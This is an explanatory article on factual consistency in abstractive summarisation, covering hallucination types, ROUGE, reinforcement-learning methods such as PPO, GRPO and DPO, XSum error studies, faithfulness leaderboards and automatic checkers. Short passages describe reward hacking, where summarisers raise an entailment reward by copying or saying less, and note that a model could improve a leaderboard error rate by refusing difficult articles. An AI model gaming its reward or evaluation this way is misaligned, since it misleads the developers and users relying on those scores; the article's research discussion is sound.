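# Factual consistency of abstractive summaries and its improvement by reinforcement learning

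## Abstractive summaries, factual consistency and reinforcement learning: the basics

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a short text from a longer one, called the source. Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source, while abstractive summarisers write new ones. Large language models write abstractive summaries unless a user asks them to quote. Many datasets pair each source with a human-written summary, called the reference, which is used as an example answer in training and as a standard of comparison in evaluation.

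An extractive summary can mislead by leaving things out, but all its sentences come from the source. An abstractive summary can also contain claims that the source doesn't support. The summariser may drop a "not" or add a figure that isn't in the source, and the result still reads as smoothly as a correct summary. Researchers have tried to reduce such errors with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own summaries and training makes the model more likely to produce summaries like those that scored well.

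### Consistency with the source

A summary is factually consistent if its source supports everything stated in it. Many papers call such a summary "faithful". For judging single sentences, *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires that the source directly support or trivially entail every factual claim. Here, a source entails a claim if, roughly, a person who had read the source would conclude that the claim is true. Under the annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence stays consistent if it leaves out details, paraphrases, or replaces a specific term with a broader one. Because omission does not count as a fault, a summary of one trivial sentence can be fully consistent.

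Factual consistency is also different from truth. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give an example in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In a news article, a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament about asylum seekers, and the summariser wrote of "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are both right, but neither appears in the article, so the summary is inconsistent by the definition above. Conversely, if an article misprints a date, a summary that repeats the wrong date is consistent but false.

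A hallucination is a statement in a summary that the source does not support, and researchers disagree about whether true ones are faults. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, considered them acceptable where they improve the summary and agree with background knowledge. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, argued that checks against the source alone are unfair to human writers, who often add context on purpose. On a dataset of science news, they found that human references scored below the average of five language models under such checks, but that their scores recovered once the checks drew on outside knowledge. The practical argument for the stricter standard is that someone who reads only the summary cannot tell a true addition from an invented one. In a medical report, for example,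 a plausible addition may belong to another patient.

The line between the two is hard to draw. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal test. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ knowledge about the outside world and $s$ a sentence of the summary, and read $\vDash$ as "entails". The document supports the sentence if $D \vDash s$ and contradicts it if $D \vDash \neg s$. If neither holds, the sentence is "out-dependent" if it follows from $D$ and $E$ together, and fabricated if it does not. In the paper's example of out-dependence, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary describes this as winning the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will find that fully supported, while someone who has never heard of the jacket will find no support at all. About 9% of the generated sentences, averaged over the models in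 the study, were out-dependent, so human judges with the same instructions can be expected to disagree over some sentences merely because they know different things.

Errors also differ in where their material comes from. Take this invented article:

> The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. In March, engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's five supports. Councillor Dana Price expects the bridge to reopen in October. The council did not approve a second crossing.

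"Engineers found cracks in all five supports" is an intrinsic error because it misrepresents material from the article. "The council approved a second crossing" is another, since it drops one word and reverses the decision. "The repairs will cost £2 million" is an extrinsic error because the article contains no cost, and by this standard it would still be one if the council's accounts showed that sum. An intrinsic error need not contradict the article outright. "Dana Price found the cracks" is intrinsic because it links the wrong person to the event, although the article doesn't strictly rule out that Price was among the engineers.

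### Maximum likelihood and ROUGE

The standard way to train an abstractive summariser is maximum likelihood: developers adjust the model until the reference summaries are as probable as possible given their sources. For one source and its reference, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y^*$ is the reference, $T$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), $y^*_t$ is its token number $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before that token. $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token.

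The formula adds up one term per word, and each term depends only on the probability of the reference word, not on which other words the model might have written. Suppose the model gives the reference word a probability of 0.5. The loss at that point is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, whether the other half is on a harmless synonym ("shut" for "close"), a wrong name (a different councillor's for "Price") or a word that reverses a decision ("approve" for "not" in "did not approve"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, list this among the reasons why maximum likelihood falls short of what people want from a summary.

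A second difficulty is exposure bias. During training, the model always continues a human writer's words, but in use it continues its own. If the fourth word of a summary is wrong, the model has to continue from a mistake, which its training never prepared it to do.

For evaluation, the traditional score is ROUGE, which measures the overlap of words between a summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its common form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. With the reference "the council will close the bridge", two candidate summaries come out as follows:

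- "the council will not close the bridge": $2 \times 6 / (7 + 6) = 0.92$
- "councillors voted to shut the bridge": $2 \times 2 / (6 + 6) = 0.33$

ROUGE-L can score a false summary above a correct one. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The human summary noted a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. A summary that denied it scored 0.77, while a correct but wordier one scored 0.44.

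### The summariser as a policy

Reinforcement learning replaces the word-by-word comparison with a score for the model's own output. In its vocabulary the summariser is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. The action is the next word, and the situation in which the policy acts consists of the source and the words so far. The score, or reward, normally arrives only when the summary is finished. For most purposes one can therefore treat the whole summary $y$ as a single action with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Training tries to raise the expected reward

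$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

where the sum runs over all possible summaries and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for summary $y$ of source $x$.

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many summaries. But since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of $J$ (the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that $J$ rises fastest) is an average over summaries that the policy itself produces. A single sample $y_s$ already gives a usable estimate:

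$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \big(r(x, y_s) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)$$

This is the policy gradient, where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters and $b$ is a baseline, a typical reward for this source. The update makes all the words of the sampled summary more probable if its reward exceeds the baseline and less probable if it falls short. The formula uses only the reward's value, not its derivative, so almost any checker, meaning an automatic method that scores a summary's correctness, can serve as the reward.

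Without the baseline, a reward between 0 and 1 would raise the probability of every sampled summary, even bad ones, and the model would learn to prefer good ones only slowly because the updates are noisy. Subtracting $b$ leaves the average direction unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the sample, because the probabilities add up to one and so their gradients add up to zero. Zhang and colleagues use the reward of the summary that the model produces by taking the most probable word at each step as the baseline. If that summary's reward is 0.7 and the sampled summary's is 0.4, the factor in front is −0.3.

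That factor applies to every word in the sampled summary, correct or false, because a single score does not show where the error is. Separating the false word's effect on the score from that of the correct words takes many samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, reduces this problem with a second network, the value function, which estimates after each word how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy.

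A policy that training pushes hard enough towards one number may forget how to write. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It changes the reward to

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, frozen before reinforcement learning begins (the "ref" has nothing to do with reference summaries), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has made a summary twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the deduction is $0.1 \times \log 20$, or about 0.3. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those on which the reward model learned to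 judge. Zhang and colleagues guard the language differently: they leave the maximum-likelihood loss in the training objective as one of several weighted terms.

### GRPO and DPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, dispenses with the value function and takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same input. The policy writes $G$ summaries of one source, the checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each summary receives the advantage

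$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $\text{std}$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The advantage takes the place of $r - b$ in the update and applies to every word of the summary. As in PPO, a limit on the change in each word's probability keeps single updates small; the KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss. Four summaries of the Harwick article, with invented rewards, show the arithmetic. Their mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.3.

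| Summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge will close for repairs. | 0.9 | +1.00 |
| Harwick council voted to close a cracked bridge. | 0.7 | +0.33 |
| The Mill Street bridge should reopen in October. | 0.7 | +0.33 |
| The council approved a second crossing. | 0.1 | −1.67 |

The advantages depend only on how the rewards within a group compare. Rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.55 would yield the same four advantages, even though the checker scored the summaries almost equally, so GRPO can amplify small and possibly meaningless differences between the checker's scores. If all four rewards were equal, the model would learn nothing from the group. GRPO needs no memory for a value function, but, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, it usually needs many more samples per input. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments drew 64 for each question.

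Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the reward during training altogether and works from pairs of summaries, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. One can turn this round and express the reward through the policy. In the difference between two rewards for the same source the unknown constant of proportionality cancels, and the result is a loss that contains no reward at all:

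$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d(y_w) - d(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ the rejected one, $d(y)$ the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ from the KL penalty, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1; $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are as before. At the start the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred summary and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have more weight in the update. The loss depends only on the difference between $d(y_w)$ and $d(y_l)$, so it can fall even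 while the preferred summary becomes less probable, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The preferences originally came from people, but a checker can also supply them. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) labels pairs of machine-written summaries with several automatic checkers and keeps only the pairs on which the checkers agree.

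### Comparing with the source or with a reference

With any of these algorithms, researchers must still decide what the reward should measure. Zhang and colleagues used a reference-based reward. A program extracts the diagnoses from the generated summary and from the radiologist's summary, and the reward is the share on which the two agree. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a source-based reward, the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary, as estimated by a separate model. This reward doesn't require a reference summary, so training can also use documents that nobody has summarised.

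Reference-based and source-based rewards can conflict. Suppose the journalist who wrote the reference for the Harwick article included the price of the repairs, which the article doesn't give: "The bridge will close for repairs costing £2 million." A generated summary with the same figure gains under a reference-based reward and loses under a source-based one. A summary that mentions the reopening in October is fully supported by the article, but a reference-based reward gives it no credit for that detail. A reference-based reward thus measures consistency only as far as the reference is itself consistent, and it treats one writer's choice of content as the right one. Its advantage is that it registers omissions. The reward of Zhang and colleagues penalizes leaving out a diagnosis as much as inventing one, whereas a source-based reward can give full marks to "The council voted on Tuesday."

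Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a stand-in reward as hackable if some change of policy would increase it while decreasing the true reward. Roit and colleagues expected reward hacking in summarisation with an entailment reward to produce summaries that copy the source or contain less information.

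## One-sentence news summaries: how models come to state what the article does not

In XSum, a widely used dataset that pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, most reference summaries contain facts that the article lacks. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the dataset because summarisers could score well on existing news datasets by copying. For example, the first four sentences of Daily Mail articles reached a ROUGE-1 score of 41 out of 100 against the reference, while the first sentence of XSum articles reaches only 16.

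BBC articles often open with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the source for 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017. The sources average 431 words and the references 23. About 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the source, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail.

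But a journalist writes the opening sentence to start the story, not to summarize it, and the rest of the article relies on it. One article opens by reporting that a man and a child have died after a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. With that sentence removed, the source begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", and only someone who has read the missing sentence knows which incident. If the journalist gave a full name or a year only in the opening sentence, the source no longer contains it.

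### How many summaries, and how many references, went beyond the article

In 2020 Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries state what the article does not. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models trained on XSum. PTGEN is a recurrent network that can copy words from the source, and TCONVS2S is the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues published with the dataset. TRANS2S and BERTS2S are both Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. TRANS2S started from random parameters, while BERTS2S started from BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of general text.

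Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked every unsupported stretch of text and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. The table gives percentages of summaries.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 |
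| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| Journalist (reference) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 |

The articles fully supported fewer than a quarter of the reference summaries. The models added information from outside the article slightly less often than the journalists did, but they misrepresented information in the article more than twice as often.

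The models learned from the journalists' summaries to add facts, but lacked the knowledge that made the journalists' additions correct. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google checked whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. Even for BERTS2S, which did best, all three annotators judged only 7.8% of all summaries to be unsupported by the article but true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. The researchers presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them.

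### Seven types of error

The label "intrinsic" covers mistakes that have little in common. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides errors into seven types by which part of the statement is wrong. The invented examples below refer to the Harwick article, in which engineers find cracks in a bridge in March and the council later votes on a Tuesday to close it for repairs.

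| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The council voted to demolish the bridge. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | Engineers voted to close the bridge. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | Engineers found the cracks in October. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | Engineers found cracks in the bridge. On Tuesday they voted to close it. |
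| Discourse link | The order or causal relation of two statements | The council voted to close the bridge, and engineers then found cracks. |
| Out of article | The article has no such information | The repairs will cost £2 million. |
| Grammar | The sentence has no clear meaning | The bridge cracks voted the council reopen. |

"Out of article" is another name for the extrinsic error. The coreference example shows why some errors are hard to catch one sentence at a time. "On Tuesday they voted to close it" is true if "they" means the council, and only the sentence before it makes it false.

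Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers label 2,250 machine-written summaries, with three workers per sentence. The workers' majority agreed almost perfectly with an expert on whether a sentence contained an error (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). But the workers agreed with one another much less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 even for sentences that all three thought wrong. The type labels are therefore better for describing errors than for counting them exactly. The most frequent errors in XSum summaries were out-of-article errors and entity errors.

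For XSum, Pagnoni and colleagues studied the same four models as Maynez and colleagues but found errors in 92% of the summaries, compared with an average of 77% in the earlier study. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies counted errors. Pagnoni and colleagues counted a sentence as wrong if two of three annotators said it was, while Maynez and colleagues counted an error only if all three marked the same word.

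### Why the models invent

Maximum likelihood rewards a model for predicting the reference, whether or not the source supports it. Suppose half of all references about council repairs give a cost that the article lacks, and ten different sums are equally common. The loss is lowest if the model states a cost half the time and gives each sum a probability of 5%. When it does state a cost, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. Training has worked as designed, because the source doesn't show which sum is right and the model can learn only that such sentences tend to contain one.

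PTGEN's error rates are evidence that the training data matter this much. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 26% of its summaries when it was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and in more than 96% when it was trained on XSum. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since PTGEN mostly copied whole sentences from the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Changing the training data while keeping the task the same is a better test. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments by other researchers. In one, summaries became more faithful when training skipped words in the references that the source did not support. In the other, longer training on flawed references made summaries less consistent, and giving less weight to words that were very hard for the model to predict helped.

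When a model has learned that a name or a year belongs at some point in the sentence, but the article doesn't supply one, it fills the gap with associations from its training text. Maynez and colleagues describe a summariser doing this as working more like an open-ended language model, which continues a text plausibly without regard to a source. One news article they examine reports how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the reference summary and one by a pretrained GPT model both give it as 2016. The GPT summary also calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is not the name of any Conservative MP.

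Pretraining thus has both benefits and drawbacks. BERTS2S had the largest shares of fully supported summaries and of true additions. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method for replacing unsupported names in finished summaries with names from the article. The method failed where the article contained no correct replacement. This happened most with pretrained models, which the paper attributes to associations left over from pretraining.

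An early error then affects the words after it, because the model bases each new word on those it has already written. PTGEN began its summary of the Goldsmith article with "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor". The article mentions UKIP only because Goldsmith hoped to win over some of its supporters. Nigel Farage led the party for much of that period, and BBC articles often called him "UKIP leader Nigel Farage". Most likely, PTGEN wrongly started with "UKIP", added "leader Nigel" because those words often followed it in training, and then copied the surname from the article. PTGEN had no pretraining, so it must have learned the association from XSum.

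### Decoding

A trained model only supplies probabilities, and a separate decoding strategy uses them to produce a text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search keeps several partial summaries as it goes and finally chooses the one with the highest total probability. Random sampling picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities.

Suppose the model has written "Harwick council will" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "open" and 0.4 to "close". The article mentions nothing that the council will open, so even the most likely continuation of "open", "a second crossing", has a probability of only 0.4. After "close", "the Mill Street bridge" has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "open" and ends with a total probability of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. A beam search with two candidates keeps both verbs and finds the more probable sentence,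 with a total of $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Beam search can therefore drop a false start when nothing in the article makes a continuation likely.

Sampling has the opposite effect, because it sometimes picks unlikely words. If each word had a 3% chance of introducing something unsupported, about half of all 23-word summaries would contain at least one such word, since $0.97^{23} \approx 0.50$.

Ye and colleagues compared the three strategies to decide which to use in their training experiments, and settled mainly on beam search and greedy decoding. They ran the comparison on XSum and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, and scored the results with AlignScore, an automatic checker that gives higher scores to summaries better supported by their source.

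| Model | XSum: beam | greedy | random | TL;DR: beam | greedy | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 89.6 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

Beam search scored highest for every model on both datasets. It mostly beat greedy decoding by a few points, while random sampling lowered BART's score on XSum by 43 points. LLaMA's score fell less than half as much, probably because LLaMA concentrates its probability on fewer words. These drops matter because, as Ye and colleagues note, recent language models often use sampling to make their output more varied.

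The table also suggests that training models to imitate XSum's flawed references lowers their scores. LLaMA and DeepSeek had only been instructed to summarise, and with beam search they score 5 to 7 points lower on XSum than on TL;DR, which suggests that XSum is somewhat harder in itself. BART and GPT-J, which had been trained on each dataset's references, score 23 and 30 points lower. Size does not explain these larger drops, since GPT-J has twice as many parameters as the LLaMA model.

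### How often current models make such errors

People now usually ask a language model for a summary instead of training one on reference summaries. The results are far better than in 2020 but still contain errors. Huang and colleagues asked four small models to summarise XSum articles, then had GPT-4o mark any text inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o found inconsistencies in 70% of the summaries by a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 25% of those by an eight-billion-parameter one.

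Several public measurements cover larger models. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, runs a leaderboard on which its own checker, HHEM, scores summaries by many models. Human annotators labelled summaries by ten models for the FaithBench dataset. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used those labels to build a better judge, FaithJudge. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a test of answers to requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) published results for its second version in *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

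| Measurement | Material | What counts as a failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old dataset (August 2025) | About 1,000 passages, median 217 words | HHEM finds the summary unsupported | Under 1% for the best models |
| Vectara, new dataset (late 2025) | Over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens | The same, with a newer HHEM | 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |
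| FaithBench (models of 2024) | 75 articles on which checkers disagreed | Most annotators see a contradiction or an unsupported, unwanted statement | 53% over ten models |
| FaithJudge (2025) | FaithBench articles, questions and business data | A language model finds a hallucination or an invalid answer | 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B |
| FACTS Grounding, second version (December 2025) | Requests about long documents | Language models find the answer not fully grounded | 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71% for o4-mini |

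The choice of texts explains part of the spread. The best models had clustered at the top of Vectara's old leaderboard, so the company replaced its short passages with longer and more technical ones, including manuals for electronic devices. Error rates rose with both length and complexity. Several models built for step-by-step reasoning, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had error rates above 10%. FaithBench is an extreme case because it uses articles whose summaries automatic checkers disagreed about most, so its 53% applies to difficult cases and not everyday use.

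The measurements also differ in what they count as errors. FaithBench labels an addition "benign" if the article lacks it but world knowledge supports it, and the 53% excludes these. Vectara tells the model in its prompt not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, so even a true addition breaks the instructions. Vectara also leaves refusals out of the error rate and reports them separately, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. By contrast, in the first version of FACTS Grounding, as Google DeepMind described it, an answer that is correct but doesn't properly address the request fails.

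Length matters too, because a single inconsistent sentence fails the summary. If every sentence had a 2% chance of error, about 6% of three-sentence summaries would fail, and about 15% of eight-sentence ones. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore rank lower even if its error rate per sentence is no higher.

Vectara's new dataset is probably the closest match for someone who wants a long document summarized, and many leading models produce a faulty summary on it roughly one time in ten. The rates had changed little by May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 a rate of 12.0%, according to CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor that republished the figures.

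All of these rates except FaithBench's depend on an automatic judge. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had an error rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard, according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.5% for the same model, even though FaithJudge uses o3-mini itself as the judge. The two tests also use different material, but a change of judges can shift scores considerably by itself. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on the first version of FACTS Grounding, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second version, which uses improved judges.

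When Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, it missed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had labelled as containing unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 they had found consistent. On articles as hard as these, even a flawless summariser might therefore receive an error rate of about 13%. Among ten models, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 possible pairs differently from the human annotators, while Vectara's old leaderboard did so for 16.

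## How automatic checkers measure factual consistency

Developers have built automatic checkers of factual consistency in five main ways, and a single faulty sentence shows how they differ. In the Harwick article, engineers find cracks in two of a bridge's five supports. Suppose a model summarises the article like this:

> The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge, where engineers found cracks in all five supports.

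The sentence is correct except for the number of cracked supports, and 11 of its 16 pairs of neighbouring words occur in the article.

### Entailment

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, one can use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and take the probability of entailment as the score. *TRUE* (2022), which compares 12 checkers on 11 human-labelled datasets, tests the simplest form of this method. The researchers trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on NLI examples. It takes both texts whole and returns one score. For the Harwick sentence, that score should be close to zero, because cracks in two supports do not entail cracks in five.

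It may not be, because a mostly correct text can get a high score. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which has no support. An NLI model that read both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues blame a mismatch: NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences, not from whole documents. Their checker, SummaC, therefore compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. In the example, it produced these probabilities of entailment:

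| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

For each summary sentence, the simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in its column, which comes from the document sentence that best supports it. It then averages these values. The result is 0.67, and without the third summary sentence it would be 0.985. The columns also show which summary sentence is poorly supported. A second version sorts all the values in a column into 50 bins and feeds them to a small trained layer, which makes the score less dependent on a single extreme value.

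SummaC would probably give the Harwick sentence a low score, but partly for a reason unrelated to its error. The article reports the vote in its first sentence and the cracks in its second, so neither entails the whole summary sentence. A corrected version, with cracks in "two of the five supports", would have the same problem. Laban and colleagues foresaw this difficulty with summary sentences that combine facts from several source sentences. Splitting the document into two-sentence blocks helps in the Harwick case, but not when the facts are further apart.

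Splitting texts into sentences also matters less with better NLI models. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. With one NLI model, the simpler version of SummaC scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With another, whose training also included pairs based on small factual edits to Wikipedia, it scored 72.1% on both.

Entailment checkers are fairly fast. On one graphics card, SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, and a smaller NLI model reading whole texts processed 6,200. Their main weakness is that they miss subtle errors. In one example from *TRUE*, the source calls "philately" the English version of a French word, but the text being checked calls it a French word. The three best checkers in the comparison all missed the difference. These checkers also became less accurate when sources exceeded about 200 words.

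### Questions and answers

Another approach treats checking as a reading test. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions to which they are the answers. QAGS keeps the 20 most probable questions.
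2. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. QAGS compares the two answers by the words they share, with the same formula as ROUGE-1.
4. The average over all questions is the score.

With three questions, the Harwick sentence might come out as follows:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
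| What did the council vote to close? | the Mill Street bridge | the Mill Street bridge | 1.00 |
| Who found cracks? | engineers | engineers | 1.00 |
| Where were the cracks? | all five supports | two of the bridge's five supports | 0.44 |

The third question exposes the error and shows where it is, but the average is still 0.81, partly because the wrong answer shares two words with the right one. Q², a later checker of the same kind, replaces the word overlap with an NLI model. "Two of the bridge's five supports" does not entail "all five supports", so the third question would score about 0 and the average would drop to 0.67. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and answers them from the summary, so it detects omissions as well. QAFactEval is another checker that compares answers.

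These checkers can miss an error in a verb, because their questions are mostly about names and noun phrases. For the false summary "The council approved a second crossing", a natural question is "What did the council approve?" According to the article, the council did *not* approve a second crossing, but a model that looks for matching words may still answer "a second crossing". This matches the answer from the summary, so the checker misses the error.

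Question-answering checkers are also slow, since each summary requires many questions and twice as many answers. QuestEval processed about 23 documents a minute in the test by Laban and colleagues, roughly a twentieth of SummaC's speed. Ye and colleagues left such checkers out of their training experiments because of their slowness and the lack of a question-writing model for Reddit posts.

For CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. For XSum summaries, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17. On CNN and Daily Mail, it rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.58 with fifty.

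Checkers based on question answering and those based on entailment seem to fail on different texts. *TRUE* measures how often a checker scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Averaged over nine datasets, the T5 entailment model did so 81.5% of the time and Q², which uses question answering, 80.7%. Averaging their scores with SummaC's raised this to 86.0%.

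### Classifiers trained to find inconsistencies

NLI and question-answering models were made for other tasks. A developer can instead train a classifier directly on pairs of a source and a claim, each labelled as supported or unsupported. Human labels are expensive, so most training examples come from elsewhere.

FactCC, an early checker, was trained on errors a program had inserted by rule, for instance by negating a sentence. It was very fast, processing 13,900 documents a minute, but it detected little beyond the kinds of error it had trained on. In tests by Laban and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 76% on the dataset its own developers had labelled and 58% on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues.

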